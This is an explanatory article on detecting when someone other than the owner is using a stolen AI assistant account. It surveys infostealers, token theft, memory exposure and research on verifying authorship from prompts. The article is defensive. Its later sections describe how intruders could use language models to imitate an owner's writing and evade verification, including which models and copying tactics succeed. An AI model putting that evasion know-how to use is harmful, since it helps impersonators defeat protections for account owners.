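# Detecting a change of speaker on a stolen AI assistant account

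## What a stolen assistant account holds, and who could notice the thief

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Most people use them through a personal account, and many assistants now have a memory, which stores facts about the account's owner for use in later conversations. An intruder, meaning anyone who uses the account without the owner's permission, therefore gets access to an assistant that may have stored the owner's name, job, plans and illnesses. Detecting a change of speaker means working out that the messages on an account have started to come from someone other than the owner. The evidence could be writing that does not look like the owner's, statements that contradict the stored memory, requests the owner would not normally make, or a new device or place. The provider is the company that runs the assistant and holds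 its logs.

### How intruders get in

Much of the theft starts on the owner's computer. Infostealers are malicious programs that usually arrive with unofficial downloads and copy whatever the browser has saved, including passwords and session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a browser logged in. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that a thief who replays a copied token continues the owner's session without entering a password or a second factor. Browser extensions can also steal tokens. eSecurity Planet's *LayerX Finds Malicious ChatGPT Extensions Hijack User Accounts* describes extensions that copied the token from ChatGPT's web requests and sent it to the attacker.

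Other intruders never touch the owner's machine. Phishing attackers trick the owner into typing a password on a fake login page. A password that leaks from one website also opens every other account where the owner reused it. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) links a recent wave of account takeovers to weaknesses as basic as stolen passwords. An attacker who already controls the owner's email or phone number can try the account's recovery process instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) gives that risk as the reason for disabling email and SMS recovery on accounts that opt in to a stricter mode.

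A partner or colleague may need none of this, because the laptop is open and the browser is logged in. There is little evidence about this kind of access. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Introduces Password-Free Login for Millions of ChatGPT Users* mentions snooping on a laptop left open in a coffee shop as a reason for shorter login sessions. Counts of stolen credentials cannot include such cases, because the intruder takes nothing that could later appear for sale.

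### What the credential counts measure

The most commonly cited figure for the size of the problem comes from IBM (2026), which announced in February that infostealers had exposed over 300,000 ChatGPT credentials in 2025. According to the summary page of IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026), none of the credentials that sellers posted was still valid, and they matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier. The press release omits this. The figure is therefore not a count of stolen accounts, and although IBM saw the credentials on sale in 2025, much of the theft was older.

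Ryan Anschutz, who leads IBM's incident response in North America, told Hurley in *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials* that the volume of stolen credentials was consistent with the prior year. The count leaves out accounts that people enter through a Google, Microsoft or Apple login, because the stolen data then contains no password specific to the assistant and IBM's researchers could not identify those accounts.

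Stolen session tokens also stop working over time. Okta, a login security company, searched a free sample of infostealer data that criminals released on August 2, 2026. The sample came from 5,871 infected machines and contained 561 distinct Anthropic tokens, of which 164 had not expired by the release date. Even an unexpired token fails if someone has already ended the session.

*Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections*, by Kovacs, describes an email in which Anthropic, the provider of Claude, told affected customers that an attacker had found Claude sessions in data stolen by infostealer malware and used them. Some owners had seen their usage limits drain while they were not using Claude. Anthropic signed out the sessions, removed the saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorized. The case shows that takeovers happen and that a provider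 can notice them, but not how common they are, because Kovacs does not say how many accounts were affected.

### What the account contains

The chat history is the largest part of what a thief gets from a stolen assistant account. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analyzed ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated to research. The median user had 75 conversations and 427 messages. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to screen the conversations, and it classified about 21 percent as containing health information.

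Stored memory is smaller than the chat history and more convenient for an intruder in a hurry. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, contrasts a sprawling chat history with the memory file, an edited selection of what seemed worth keeping. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. GPT-4o labeled 28 percent of the entries as personal data under European law and 52 percent as containing psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on a check sample.

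ChatGPT had written 96 percent of those entries without a request from the user. Zaman and Hoque found over 95 percent in a separate sample. Both teams looked for phrases such as "remember this" in the preceding message, so they would have missed requests worded unusually, but only a great many missed requests would change the result substantially. Most owners therefore never chose the facts that an intruder can now look up, and may never have read them.

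The account can also give a thief access to data outside the assistant. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory may draw on, and eSecurity Planet reports that a stolen token can also open Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. A thief can also take the account's paid usage. In the Claude case, the attackers used up the victims' usage limits, and an intruder who finds a payment card on file can buy more.

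### Three intruders

Different people want different parts of this, and they behave differently once inside.

**The reseller** wants the account's paid usage. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes "transfer stations", services that sell cheap access to AI models, often using stolen credentials. Many of their customers are developers who want to pay less. The person typing into the account may not know whose it is or have any interest in the owner's life.

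**The stranger looking for secrets** wants the history, the memory and the files. Anschutz compared this intruder to a criminal who gets into a company's email and watches it. An intruder who only reads old conversations types nothing, so there is no change of speaker to detect, and neither writing style nor contradicted facts can reveal the intrusion.

**Someone the owner knows**, such as a partner, relative or colleague, may want to read what the account holds, snoop by asking the assistant questions, or just use the subscription without paying. This person may use the owner's computer in the owner's home, and already knows many of the facts in the assistant's memory.

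### How assistant memory reaches the model

ChatGPT has the best-documented memory of the large assistants, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of it. The first, from April 2024, was a list of notes that the model saved during a conversation, mostly when it was given a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which writes memories from the chat history. The 2026 version relies much more on dreaming and revises memories as time passes, so that a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

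Software stores the memories as text and places some of that text in the model's context, the material the model processes before it answers. The model itself does not change. In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated what the software placed there, mainly by asking ChatGPT to print it. According to *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, his article on Embrace The Red, the context held the dated list of saved notes, several sections of conclusions about the user, and a record of roughly 40 recent conversations, with every message the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rehberger also asked three times about specific older conversations, and ChatGPT could not find them.

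Retrieval has since become more selective. OpenAI now states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, and does not search the history every time. This suits personalization but makes detection harder, because the model can answer without retrieving the one stored fact that would expose an intruder.

Two other features help the intruder. Anyone logged in can open the memory summary or ask ChatGPT what it remembers. The background process also learns from whatever someone types into the account, so an intruder who stays for weeks will gradually add information about themselves to the owner's profile. An intruder who wants to leave no trace in the profile can open a temporary chat, which neither creates nor updates memories, and can set it to ignore existing ones.

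Some assistants keep their memory on the owner's computer, where malware can steal it directly. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes the theft of keys and memory logs from one such assistant, OpenClaw.

### The model and the provider

The assistant model and the provider could each notice the change of speaker, but they have access to very different information. The model has the current conversation, the memories that the software retrieves, and whatever account details the provider gives it. The provider has the logins, devices, payment records and past conversations for this account and all the others.

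In 2025, the account details in the model's context were richer than most users would guess. When Rehberger used ChatGPT in a browser, he found a section of 17 entries, including the age of the account, the type of device, the browser, the screen size, the country, the local hour, the number of active days in the past month and the average length of the user's messages. He warns that the model could have made some of this up, and one printout listed three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But he got consistent results from two accounts. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who got similar output. Willison's prompt already named the section headings, so his result is weaker confirmation than it looks.

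It is unclear whether today's models still receive those entries. The current OpenAI help page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as sources, but does not mention device or browser details. The 2025 list shows that a provider can give such data to the model, but not that every assistant receives it.

Even that list would have supported only some comparisons, because detecting a change requires both the present value and the usual one. The model had both for message length, since the list included the average and the conversation contained the new messages. For location, it had the current country and perhaps a saved note that the owner lives in Seattle. For the device, it had only the current browser and screen, with no record of what the owner normally used, so it could not have told a new laptop from the usual one.

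The provider can hold both halves of each comparison. It can also compare accounts, which matters most against the reseller, because a thousand accounts that begin to behave alike on the same day form a pattern that no single conversation contains. In the Claude case, the provider detected the activity, and nothing in Kovacs's report suggests that the model played any part. The provider can still miss an intruder. OpenAI sends owners login alerts in its stricter mode, but a thief with a copied session token does not need to log in. Someone the owner knows, using the computer at the owner's desk, produces no unfamiliar device or address, so the conversation may be the only evidence of the intrusion.

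### Verification, identification and the two kinds of error

Whoever monitors the account has to decide whether the speaker is the owner, a task called verification. Identification is the task of deciding which of many people is speaking. The two are easy to confuse, but good results in one do not carry over to the other. A program that identifies an author from a list of ten can choose the nearest match because the right answer is on the list. On a stolen account, the speaker could be anyone, so the system needs a limit on how far behavior can depart from the owner's usual pattern before it counts as someone else's. Identification is useful in narrower cases, such as when family members share an account and the provider has samples from each.

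A verification system can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it flags the owner as an intruder, and a miss, when it accepts an intruder as the owner. Papers on biometrics, the measurement of bodily or behavioral traits to establish identity, call these a false reject and a false accept. How often each happens depends on the threshold, the score at which the system raises the alarm.

A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent, as a percentage of owner and intruder sessions respectively. For example, a hypothetical detector scores each session from 0 to 100 for how unlike the owner it looks, and is tested on 1,000 owner sessions and 100 intruder sessions. With the threshold at 60, it flags 50 owner sessions (a false alarm rate of 5 percent) and misses 20 intruder sessions (a miss rate of 20 percent). With the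 threshold at 40, it flags 200 owner sessions (20 percent) and misses 4 intruder sessions (4 percent). At 50, it flags 100 owner sessions and misses 10 intruder sessions, so both rates are 10 percent, which is the detector's equal error rate.

Researchers report the equal error rate because it reduces each detector to one number, which makes detectors easy to compare. It is not a recommended setting. Hurley cites a reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If a provider checked each of them once a week with a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it would flag about 80 million owners a week. A real system would therefore need a much stricter threshold, which would let more intruders through.

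## Comparing new messages with the owner's writing style

Authorship verification compares a new message with the owner's past prompts to decide whether the same person wrote both. The owner doesn't have to do anything, and the method could still work when the intruder is using the owner's computer. The comparison is difficult because a typical prompt contains very little writing.

### From past prompts to a score

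The first step is to collect prompts that the owner almost certainly wrote, and five are too few. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) tested whether a program could identify which of 1,034 ChatGPT users wrote a prompt. A program that compared words was right 39 percent of the time when it had five past prompts from each user, 57 percent with ten and 62 percent with twenty. The study used only the opening message of each conversation, because people start to copy the assistant's vocabulary as a conversation goes on.

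Next, the program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest features are counts of words and of pairs of adjacent words. A method called TF-IDF usually adjusts these counts to give more weight to words that are frequent in this prompt and rare in everyone else's. Counts of character sequences, such as every run of four characters, also pick up spelling, punctuation and word endings.

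Older research on writing style relies on function words such as "the" and "but", which people need whatever the subject, and on summary measures such as average sentence length or the share of punctuation marks. Newer programs use a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The kind of similarity depends on how developers trained the network. Developers trained many of these networks to give similar numbers to texts with the same meaning. Such networks suit this task poorly, because two people who ask the same question in different words should get very different numbers.

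The program then builds a reference for the owner. It can average the features of all past prompts into a single profile, or keep every prompt and look for the one closest to the new message. An average works well for an owner who always writes in much the same way. The second method works better for someone who types terse commands at work and long, chatty questions at home, because the average of the two styles resembles neither.

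To score a new message, most programs use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of features and ignores their overall size:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies each feature of the new message by the same feature of the owner's profile, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. With word counts, the score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in identical proportions).

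Suppose a program tracks only three features: how many times "pls", "please" and question marks appear per 100 words. The owner's profile is 4, 0 and 1. A new message with 3, 0 and 2 scores 0.94 against that profile, and a message with 0, 5 and 2 scores 0.09. If the threshold is 0.5, the program accepts the first message as the owner's and flags the second. Real systems make the same comparison with thousands of features.

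### Why prompts are harder than essays

Half of the prompts in the PromptPrint data were under about 98 characters. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) counted everything a user typed in a conversation and found a median of 45 words in general chats and 58 in sessions with coding agents. In two older datasets for authorship research, the median blog post has 335 words and the median news article has 510. Reddit posts are as short as prompts, but the Reddit dataset that Pham and colleagues list has about 300 posts per person, while their general chat data has about 7 conversations per person.

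Longer texts are much easier to match to their author. In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested 50 programs on 428,150 social media posts, books, news articles and other texts in ten languages. One task was to find another text by the same author in a pool of about 22,000. A version of the language model Llama 3.1 placed a correct text among its top five matches 14 percent of the time when the texts had at most 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 54 percent of the time when they had more than 500.

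Prompts also give the writer fewer stylistic choices. Two people who want a contract in French may both type "translate this into French". The AuthBench results are consistent with this, although the collection contains no prompts to assistants. Product and film reviews, which are often short and formulaic, were by far the hardest texts to match with their authors.

Pasted text is a separate problem because an owner who pastes in a colleague's email and asks for a summary sends a message mostly in the colleague's style. Patel and colleagues removed prompts that contained only a web address or a block of code, but they don't describe separating pasted passages from the user's own words in the remaining prompts. A provider could do better by having its app record which parts of a message were pasted.

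### Testing prompts as an identity check

Patel and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They selected English-speaking users with at least 20 suitable prompts and kept 20 from each, or 20,680 in all. In each of five rounds, they enrolled about 828 users, using 16 of each person's prompts to build a profile, two for tuning and two for testing. The other 206 or so users, from whom the program had no earlier data, acted as impostors.

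The study tested identification among the enrolled users, and verification with the impostors' prompts added.

| What the program compares | Correct identification | Equal error rate | Genuine prompts accepted when 1% of impostor prompts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 63.0% | 38.1% | 16.6% |
| Character sequences | 54.2% | 45.2% | 14.7% |
| Meaning (neural embeddings) | 52.4% | 46.4% | 20.3% |
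| Ten measures of style | 24.9% | 68.4% | 8.3% |
| Words and meaning combined | 64.2% | 42.1% | 16.1% |

The best program correctly identified who wrote a prompt 64.2 percent of the time, even though prompts were often a single sentence. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time.

Verification was poor, with a best equal error rate of 38.1 percent, where random guessing would give 50. Patel and colleagues set the word-based program's threshold so that only 1 percent of impostor prompts passed. At that setting, the program accepted 16.6 percent of genuine prompts, so an assistant using it would flag its owner on about five prompts out of six. The embedding program did slightly better, accepting 20.3 percent, but both figures varied by about four points between rounds, so the difference may be due to chance.

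A provider would find it more useful to know how many intruders the program still catches when it flags only 1 percent of owner prompts, but Patel and colleagues do not report this.

### Why identification can work when verification fails

Identification only compares scores for the same prompt. Verification applies one threshold to all prompts, including those that score low no matter who wrote them.

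Suppose an owner sends two messages. The long one scores 0.60 against the owner's profile and at most 0.40 against any other, while the short one scores 0.25 and at most 0.20. An identification program correctly attributes both to the owner. Now suppose an intruder writes a long message that scores 0.40 against the owner's profile. A threshold of 0.5 flags the intruder's message but also the owner's short one, while a threshold of 0.2 accepts both.

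Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, describe the same problem and a way to reduce it. They also score the new text against some unrelated "anchor" texts, and subtract the best of those scores from the score against the known author. A short, generic message scores low against both the author and the anchors, so the difference is easier to compare across messages. A single anchor text improved their results considerably. They drew the anchors from the same collection as the test texts and warn that this would not be feasible in most real applications. An assistant provider could do it, since it has millions of other people's prompts to use as anchors.

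Some of the gap between identification and verification in PromptPrint also comes from how the study measured them. For identification, PromptPrint used a trained classifier, which had learned which words distinguish the enrolled users from each other. For verification, it used only the cosine similarity between the new prompt and the average of the user's old ones. A verification program that learned to weight its features might do better.

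The best program can also differ between the two tasks. In AuthBench, the embedding model multilingual-e5-large was best at finding texts by the same author, but its equal error rate in verification was 15.7 percent, about twice that of the best verifier.

### Shared addresses, repeated topics and unlucky impostors

PromptPrint is the closest existing test to what a provider would need. Several features of its design affect how well its numbers apply to a stolen account, and they don't all shift the numbers in the same direction.

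WildChat does not record who its users are, so PromptPrint counts each encrypted internet address as a user. Several people in one household or office can share an address, and one person's address can change over time. Patel and colleagues argue that this noise makes identification harder, so their results are a lower bound. That is right for a family sharing a connection, but an address can also belong to a script that sends the same request hundreds of times, which is very easy to recognize.

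Pham and colleagues found evidence of such scripts in a later, larger version of WildChat. When conversations from different users began or ended with the same 50 characters, they found by manual inspection that most came from bots, so they deleted all of them. When the repeats came from one user, they kept only the first two. PromptPrint describes no comparable cleaning, and it selected the users with the most prompts, who are the most likely to be bots or people reusing a template. If someone submits "Write a product description for" followed by a different product twenty times, a program can match the twentieth prompt to the first nineteen without learning anything about that person's style.

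Topic has a similar effect. A user who spends a week asking about the same novel or piece of software will repeat its names and technical terms. PromptPrint doesn't mention any gap in time between the prompts used to build a profile and those used to test it, so both could come from the same week. Two results from Patel and colleagues suggest that topic contributes to the success of word features, which they interpret as evidence that people have stable habits of wording. The embeddings, which mainly capture meaning, still identified over half of the users. In a separate test, accuracy rose from 57 to 66 percent as the program's vocabulary grew from 5,000 to 100,000 words and word pairs, and the rarer entries in a larger vocabulary are often names and specialist terms.

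Topic is hard to remove from the comparison. Miralles-González and colleagues cite earlier work in which many supposedly neutral measures of style turned out to vary with the subject. Their own program, tested on Reddit paragraphs, scored 84 percent on the easiest set but 69 percent on a set where topic gave little help. Topic does help detect a takeover, since a stranger will usually ask about different things from the owner. But a program that has mostly learned the owner's topics will also raise an alarm when the owner starts a new job, and it will miss a takeover by a colleague who works on the same project.

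Repeated prompts and topics make PromptPrint's results look better than they should, but the way it scores impostors makes them look worse. For each impostor prompt, Patel and colleagues calculated the similarity to all 828 or so enrolled profiles and kept only the highest. This is a fair test of a system that checks whether an unknown writer matches any enrolled user. On a stolen account, the intruder's message would be compared only with the owner's profile.

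An impostor prompt that passes in PromptPrint has matched at least one of the 828 profiles, and at most all of them. So when 1 percent of impostor prompts pass, between about 0.001 percent and 1 percent would pass, on average, against a single randomly chosen owner. The published figures do not show where in that range the rate falls, but they do show that owners had to meet a standard at least as strict as a takeover check would need, and probably much stricter.

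The ten measures of style show how much this matters. With those features, a genuine prompt scored higher than an impostor prompt only 28 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. With only ten numbers per prompt, nearly any message will be close to someone's profile out of 828, and often closer than a genuine prompt is to its own author's average. Patel and colleagues nevertheless report that style had the highest "separation" of all the features, and conclude that users are highly distinctive but inconsistent. Their measure of separation is

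d′ = |μg − μi| / √(½(σg² + σi²))

where μg and μi are the average scores of genuine and impostor prompts, and σg and σi are their standard deviations. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it gives the same result whether genuine prompts score higher or impostors do. Here the impostors scored higher, so the result is better explained by the choice of impostors than by distinctive users.

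The impostors in AuthBench were much easier to detect, and its best program had an equal error rate of 7.6 percent, compared with 38.1 percent in PromptPrint. AuthBench paired every text with all the texts by other authors in the pool, instead of only the most similar one. Judging by the mix of languages in the collection, nearly nine in ten of those pairs are in two different languages, so a program can reject them without considering style.

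A test of takeover detection would compare one owner's profile with messages from one other person at a time, in the same language and with a realistic mix of topics. Neither PromptPrint nor AuthBench ran this test, so the equal error rate for a real takeover is unknown. A random stranger would probably be easier to catch than the impostors in PromptPrint, and a partner or colleague could be much harder to catch than those in AuthBench.

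### Recognizing people in later conversations

Pham and colleagues avoided some of these problems in PromptAnonBench, which tests whether a provider could recognize people who send prompts through an anonymizing service. It uses about 172,500 conversations from WildChat and about 4,000 from SWE-Chat, a collection of sessions between software developers and AI coding agents, mainly Claude Code. They identified WildChat users by internet address plus browser and language settings, and most SWE-Chat users by their name on GitHub, a website where developers store code. The GitHub names are much better evidence that two conversations came from the same person.

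The experiment also split the data by time. The provider had earlier conversations labeled with names and had to recognize people in the most recent quarter of the data. Some of those people did not appear earlier, so the program also had to decide when no known person was a match.

At a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, the embedding-based programs recognized about 50 to 75 percent of known SWE-Chat users in at least one conversation when there was no gap between the earlier and later data. For WildChat, the figure was at most about 10 percent. Random guessing recognized no more than 5 percent of SWE-Chat users and 1 percent of WildChat users.

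Several things could explain the difference between the two groups. The SWE-Chat test had only about 30 known users, compared with about 500 to 1,500 in the WildChat tests, and each developer had roughly four times as many conversations. Developers also tend to work on the same project for months. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names, but the remaining text can still make a project recognizable. When a GitHub username was missing, they sometimes used the project as the identity, so recognizing the person in those cases meant recognizing the project.

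PromptPrint and PromptAnonBench both report a false acceptance rate, but they count different things. In PromptPrint, 1 percent means that one in a hundred impostor prompts passed. In PromptAnonBench, 10 percent means that one in ten unknown people had at least one conversation that the program wrongly attributed to someone it knew. The success rates also differ, because PromptAnonBench counts a known person as recognized if the program gets just one of that person's conversations right. One correct match is enough to break someone's anonymity, which is the risk PromptAnonBench studies, but an account check has to accept nearly every conversation the owner has.

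Their per-conversation results suggest that some users are far easier to recognize than others. On WildChat, a program based on logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, recognized noticeably more conversations than the other programs but about the same number of people. Its extra successes must therefore have come mainly from people it had already recognized at least once. If this holds for assistant accounts in general, a provider could use writing style for the minority of owners who write distinctively and rely on other signals for the rest.

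The study also tested how much past text a program needs and how recent it should be. Recognition became less reliable as the gap between the earlier and later conversations grew. Pham and colleagues suggest this was because people's topics and style had changed, although the proportion of known users in the test also changed. Using more history did not reliably help and sometimes made the results worse, because it also brought in more people whom the program could confuse with each other. A takeover check would avoid this problem because it compares messages with only one owner. The sensible starting point is still a profile that gives recent prompts more weight.

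Longer conversations helped the programs that used embeddings, but had an inconsistent effect on those that used character sequences. A provider could therefore wait for several messages before judging a session, so that chance variation in any one prompt matters less. Waiting would not help when all the messages differ from the profile for the same innocent reason, such as a new topic, and it would give an intruder time to read the memory and chat history.

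### Language models as judges of style

The programs described so far all calculate a score from features. A provider could instead show a language model some of the owner's past messages and a new one, and ask whether the same person wrote them. The assistant model might be able to do this during the conversation.

Huang, Chen and Shu's *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) was an influential early test of whether GPT-4 Turbo and other models could tell if the same person wrote two blog posts or emails. In one example, GPT-4 attributed two film reviews by the same person to different people because one was about a teen comedy and the other about a horror film. It answered correctly when told to ignore the topic and look at specific features such as punctuation, humor and spelling mistakes. These more detailed instructions generally improved the results, but the experiments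 were small, with 30 pairs per dataset and three repetitions.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that when the test had unequal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, the models tended to label pairs as different-author, so they balanced the test. An assistant provider cannot do that, because nearly all messages on nearly all accounts come from the owner. On a real account, the same tendency would produce false alarms.

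Miralles-González and colleagues later found that asking a model directly can fail badly when the model is smaller. They tried two published sets of instructions, including the detailed one from 2024, on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Its average F1 scores over 11 tests were 57 and 30 percent. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of the correct pairs it finds. The same model reached 75 percent when they used it in a different way.

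Their method first asks a language model to rewrite each text in a neutral style. It then shows a second model the neutral and original versions of the known text, followed by the neutral version of the new text, and measures how probable the original wording of the new text is. In symbols, if t₁ is the known text, t₂ the new one and N(t) the neutral version of a text, the score is

log P[t₂ | N(t₂); t₁, N(t₁)]

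If the same person wrote both texts, the first pair should help the model predict how that person would phrase the second. The neutral version already contains the content, so the score depends more on the wording and less on the topic. Adjusting the scores with anchor texts then makes them comparable between messages. The method requires considerable computation, because every comparison takes several runs of a language model and a provider would have to repeat it for a very large number of conversations.

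Other researchers have trained language models specifically for this task. *GerAV* (2026), a study of German texts, found that such models clearly beat older methods, and that the best one worked on both very short and very long texts. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes using ordinary software to calculate the style features first, then giving them to a language model, which compares the authors with the help of those numbers.

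The choice of impostor also affects how accurately language models recognize a writer. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested whether models could recognize a social media user's posts after seeing 20 examples. The impostor posts came from random users, from posts on similar topics, or from accounts connected to the user. Changing the source of these posts moved accuracy by about 17 percentage points, while changing the method of selecting users moved it by about 6. An accuracy figure for recognizing the owner therefore means little without a description of the intruder.

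The most widely discussed demonstration involves a different skill, identifying the author of an unfamiliar text. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from drafts she had never published. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), one passage was 125 words long, and she was logged out and using a private browser window, so the model could not have taken her name from the account. *Claude knows who you are*, a LessWrong post, describes similar results for less well-known bloggers, although the model failed to identify one of them from a much shorter passage. The model also recognized one blogger from that person's standing instructions to Claude, which are closer to a prompt than a blog post is.

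These results are not consistent. A comment on the reply post *Claude doesn't know who you are* says about half of the readers who tried it confirmed the effect and half found the opposite. Piper has also published a great deal, and the model probably learned her style and interests from it during training. Most account owners have published little or nothing, so a model would have to learn their style from the account's history.

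An assistant model may have enough of the owner's message history available. In 2025, Rehberger found roughly 40 recent conversations in ChatGPT's context, well above the ten prompts at which PromptPrint's identification results began to level off. But none of these studies tested whether a model detects a change of writer while answering a question. The nearest evidence on real prompts comes from Pham and colleagues, who had language models re-rank the matches found by their embedding programs. In these preliminary experiments, the language models cost more and did not improve the results.

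## When the intruder imitates the owner

An intruder who takes over an assistant account can read hundreds of messages the owner wrote. With that many samples, the intruder could copy the owner's writing habits by hand or ask a language model to rewrite messages in the owner's style. Either method might defeat a check that compares new messages with old ones.

Imitating the owner makes most sense for an intruder who wants to keep using the account without being noticed. A reseller's customers and a thief who only reads old conversations have no reason to do it. A partner or relative has an advantage, having read the owner's messages for years.

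In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) recount several murder cases in which the killer wrote messages as the victim. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists found that he and Debbie used them for different grammatical purposes.

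### GPT-4o as the imitator

Zeng and Nini tested whether a language model could do better. They gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The samples came from 76 Enron employees' emails, 46 people's text and chat messages, and 60 people's tweets. Within each genre, every imitation started from the same source text, so differences in content could not affect the results.

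The four kinds of prompt ranged from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which GPT-4o drafted several plans and texts and voted for the best. Six authorship verification methods then compared the imitations with the target's real writing. Three are statistical, including n-gram tracing, which measures how many nine-character sequences two texts share. The other three, AdHominem, LUAR and STAR, are neural networks.

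Zeng and Nini converted each method's output into a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the text is more probable coming from the target than from someone else, negative if the reverse is true, and close to zero if the evidence is inconclusive. The vast majority of scores were negative in all three genres, and elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the simple request. AdHominem did worst, with scores near zero. Scores were most negative for imitated tweets and least negative for imitated emails.

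Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than real texts by other people, so using GPT-4o to imitate the target would have made someone easier for those methods to detect. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 percent higher for imitations, and n-gram tracing's was 40 percent higher. These are relative increases. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100 percent, LUAR must have rejected at most 59 percent of the real emails by other people and accepted at least 41 percent as the target's own.

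### Why machine imitations stand out

To explain this, Zeng and Nini measured how repetitive the texts were, using how far each text could be compressed, how unpredictable its words were, and what share of its words were distinct. On all three measures, GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the target's real writing. People reuse favorite words and phrases, and the imitations did not repeat them often enough. This fits the results for n-gram tracing, which checks for that kind of repetition.

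The results for LUAR and STAR are harder to interpret. Zeng and Nini suggest that both may partly detect machine-written text, and so reject an imitation because it does not look human. The imitations may also have kept some of the source author's phrasing, which could explain why the methods rejected them as often as other people's texts, but not why they rejected them more often.

The study did not vary GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. A lower temperature might produce more repetitive text, and it is unclear whether such text would be harder to detect.

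### Newer models and copied sentences

GPT-4o is now an old model. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were available in January 2026. Each model received three Amazon reviews by one person and wrote a new review of a different kind of product in the same style. The test covered 100 people, chosen because their reviews were unusually consistent in style.

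LUAR then measured the cosine distance between the new review and the real ones, where a smaller distance means a closer match. In a preliminary test on a much larger group of reviewers, reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so an imitation counted as successful if its distance was below that.

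Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 percent of imitation attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 percent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Consistency in a person's reviews was the most reliable predictor of successful imitation, so these rates would probably be lower for people whose style varies more.

Gemini's result is due in large part to copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly with the simpler of two prompts, and 690 with the other, which forbade copying. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each person's real reviews with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches.

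Copying the owner's old prompts would be less useful on a stolen account, because the intruder would match the owner's style perfectly but mostly get answers to the owner's old questions. The provider has the same history, so it could also search for exact matches. A match would not prove much by itself, because some owners reuse the same prompt many times.

More skilled attackers can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite *Masks and Mimicry*, a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues, in which more strategic attacks with open-source models succeeded at impersonation up to 78 percent of the time. That maximum does not describe a typical attempt, but it shows that verification methods do not always resist imitation.

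Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one person's writing, but Gupta and Ishihara cite two 2024 studies that found it effective for generating personalized text. Zeng and Nini also mention a more patient attacker, who uses the verification system's verdicts to improve each attempt. A provider can make this harder by not revealing how it scores a message.

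### Imitating a single prompt

The imitation studies used far more text than an assistant usually receives at once. Each disputed sample in the Twitter test combined many tweets into 500 tokens, roughly twenty times the length of a typical prompt. The Amazon reviews were about 700 words each.

Short messages make imitation easier in one respect, because the intruder has less to copy. In a ten-word request, an intruder who copies the owner's lowercase letters and "pls" may have reproduced most of the visible style. Imitation may not even be necessary, since the programs in PromptPrint had trouble rejecting people who were not imitating anyone.

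Some evidence suggests, however, that language models are worse at imitating informal writing. According to Gupta and Ishihara, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues found that the models imitated news articles and emails better than blogs and forum posts. Zeng and Nini's methods firmly rejected imitated tweets, which fits this pattern. Prompts are often just as informal, so a provider that judged many of them together might catch a machine imitation that it would miss in any single message. Neither of the two imitation studies tested this on prompts.

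### Hiding a style and adopting one

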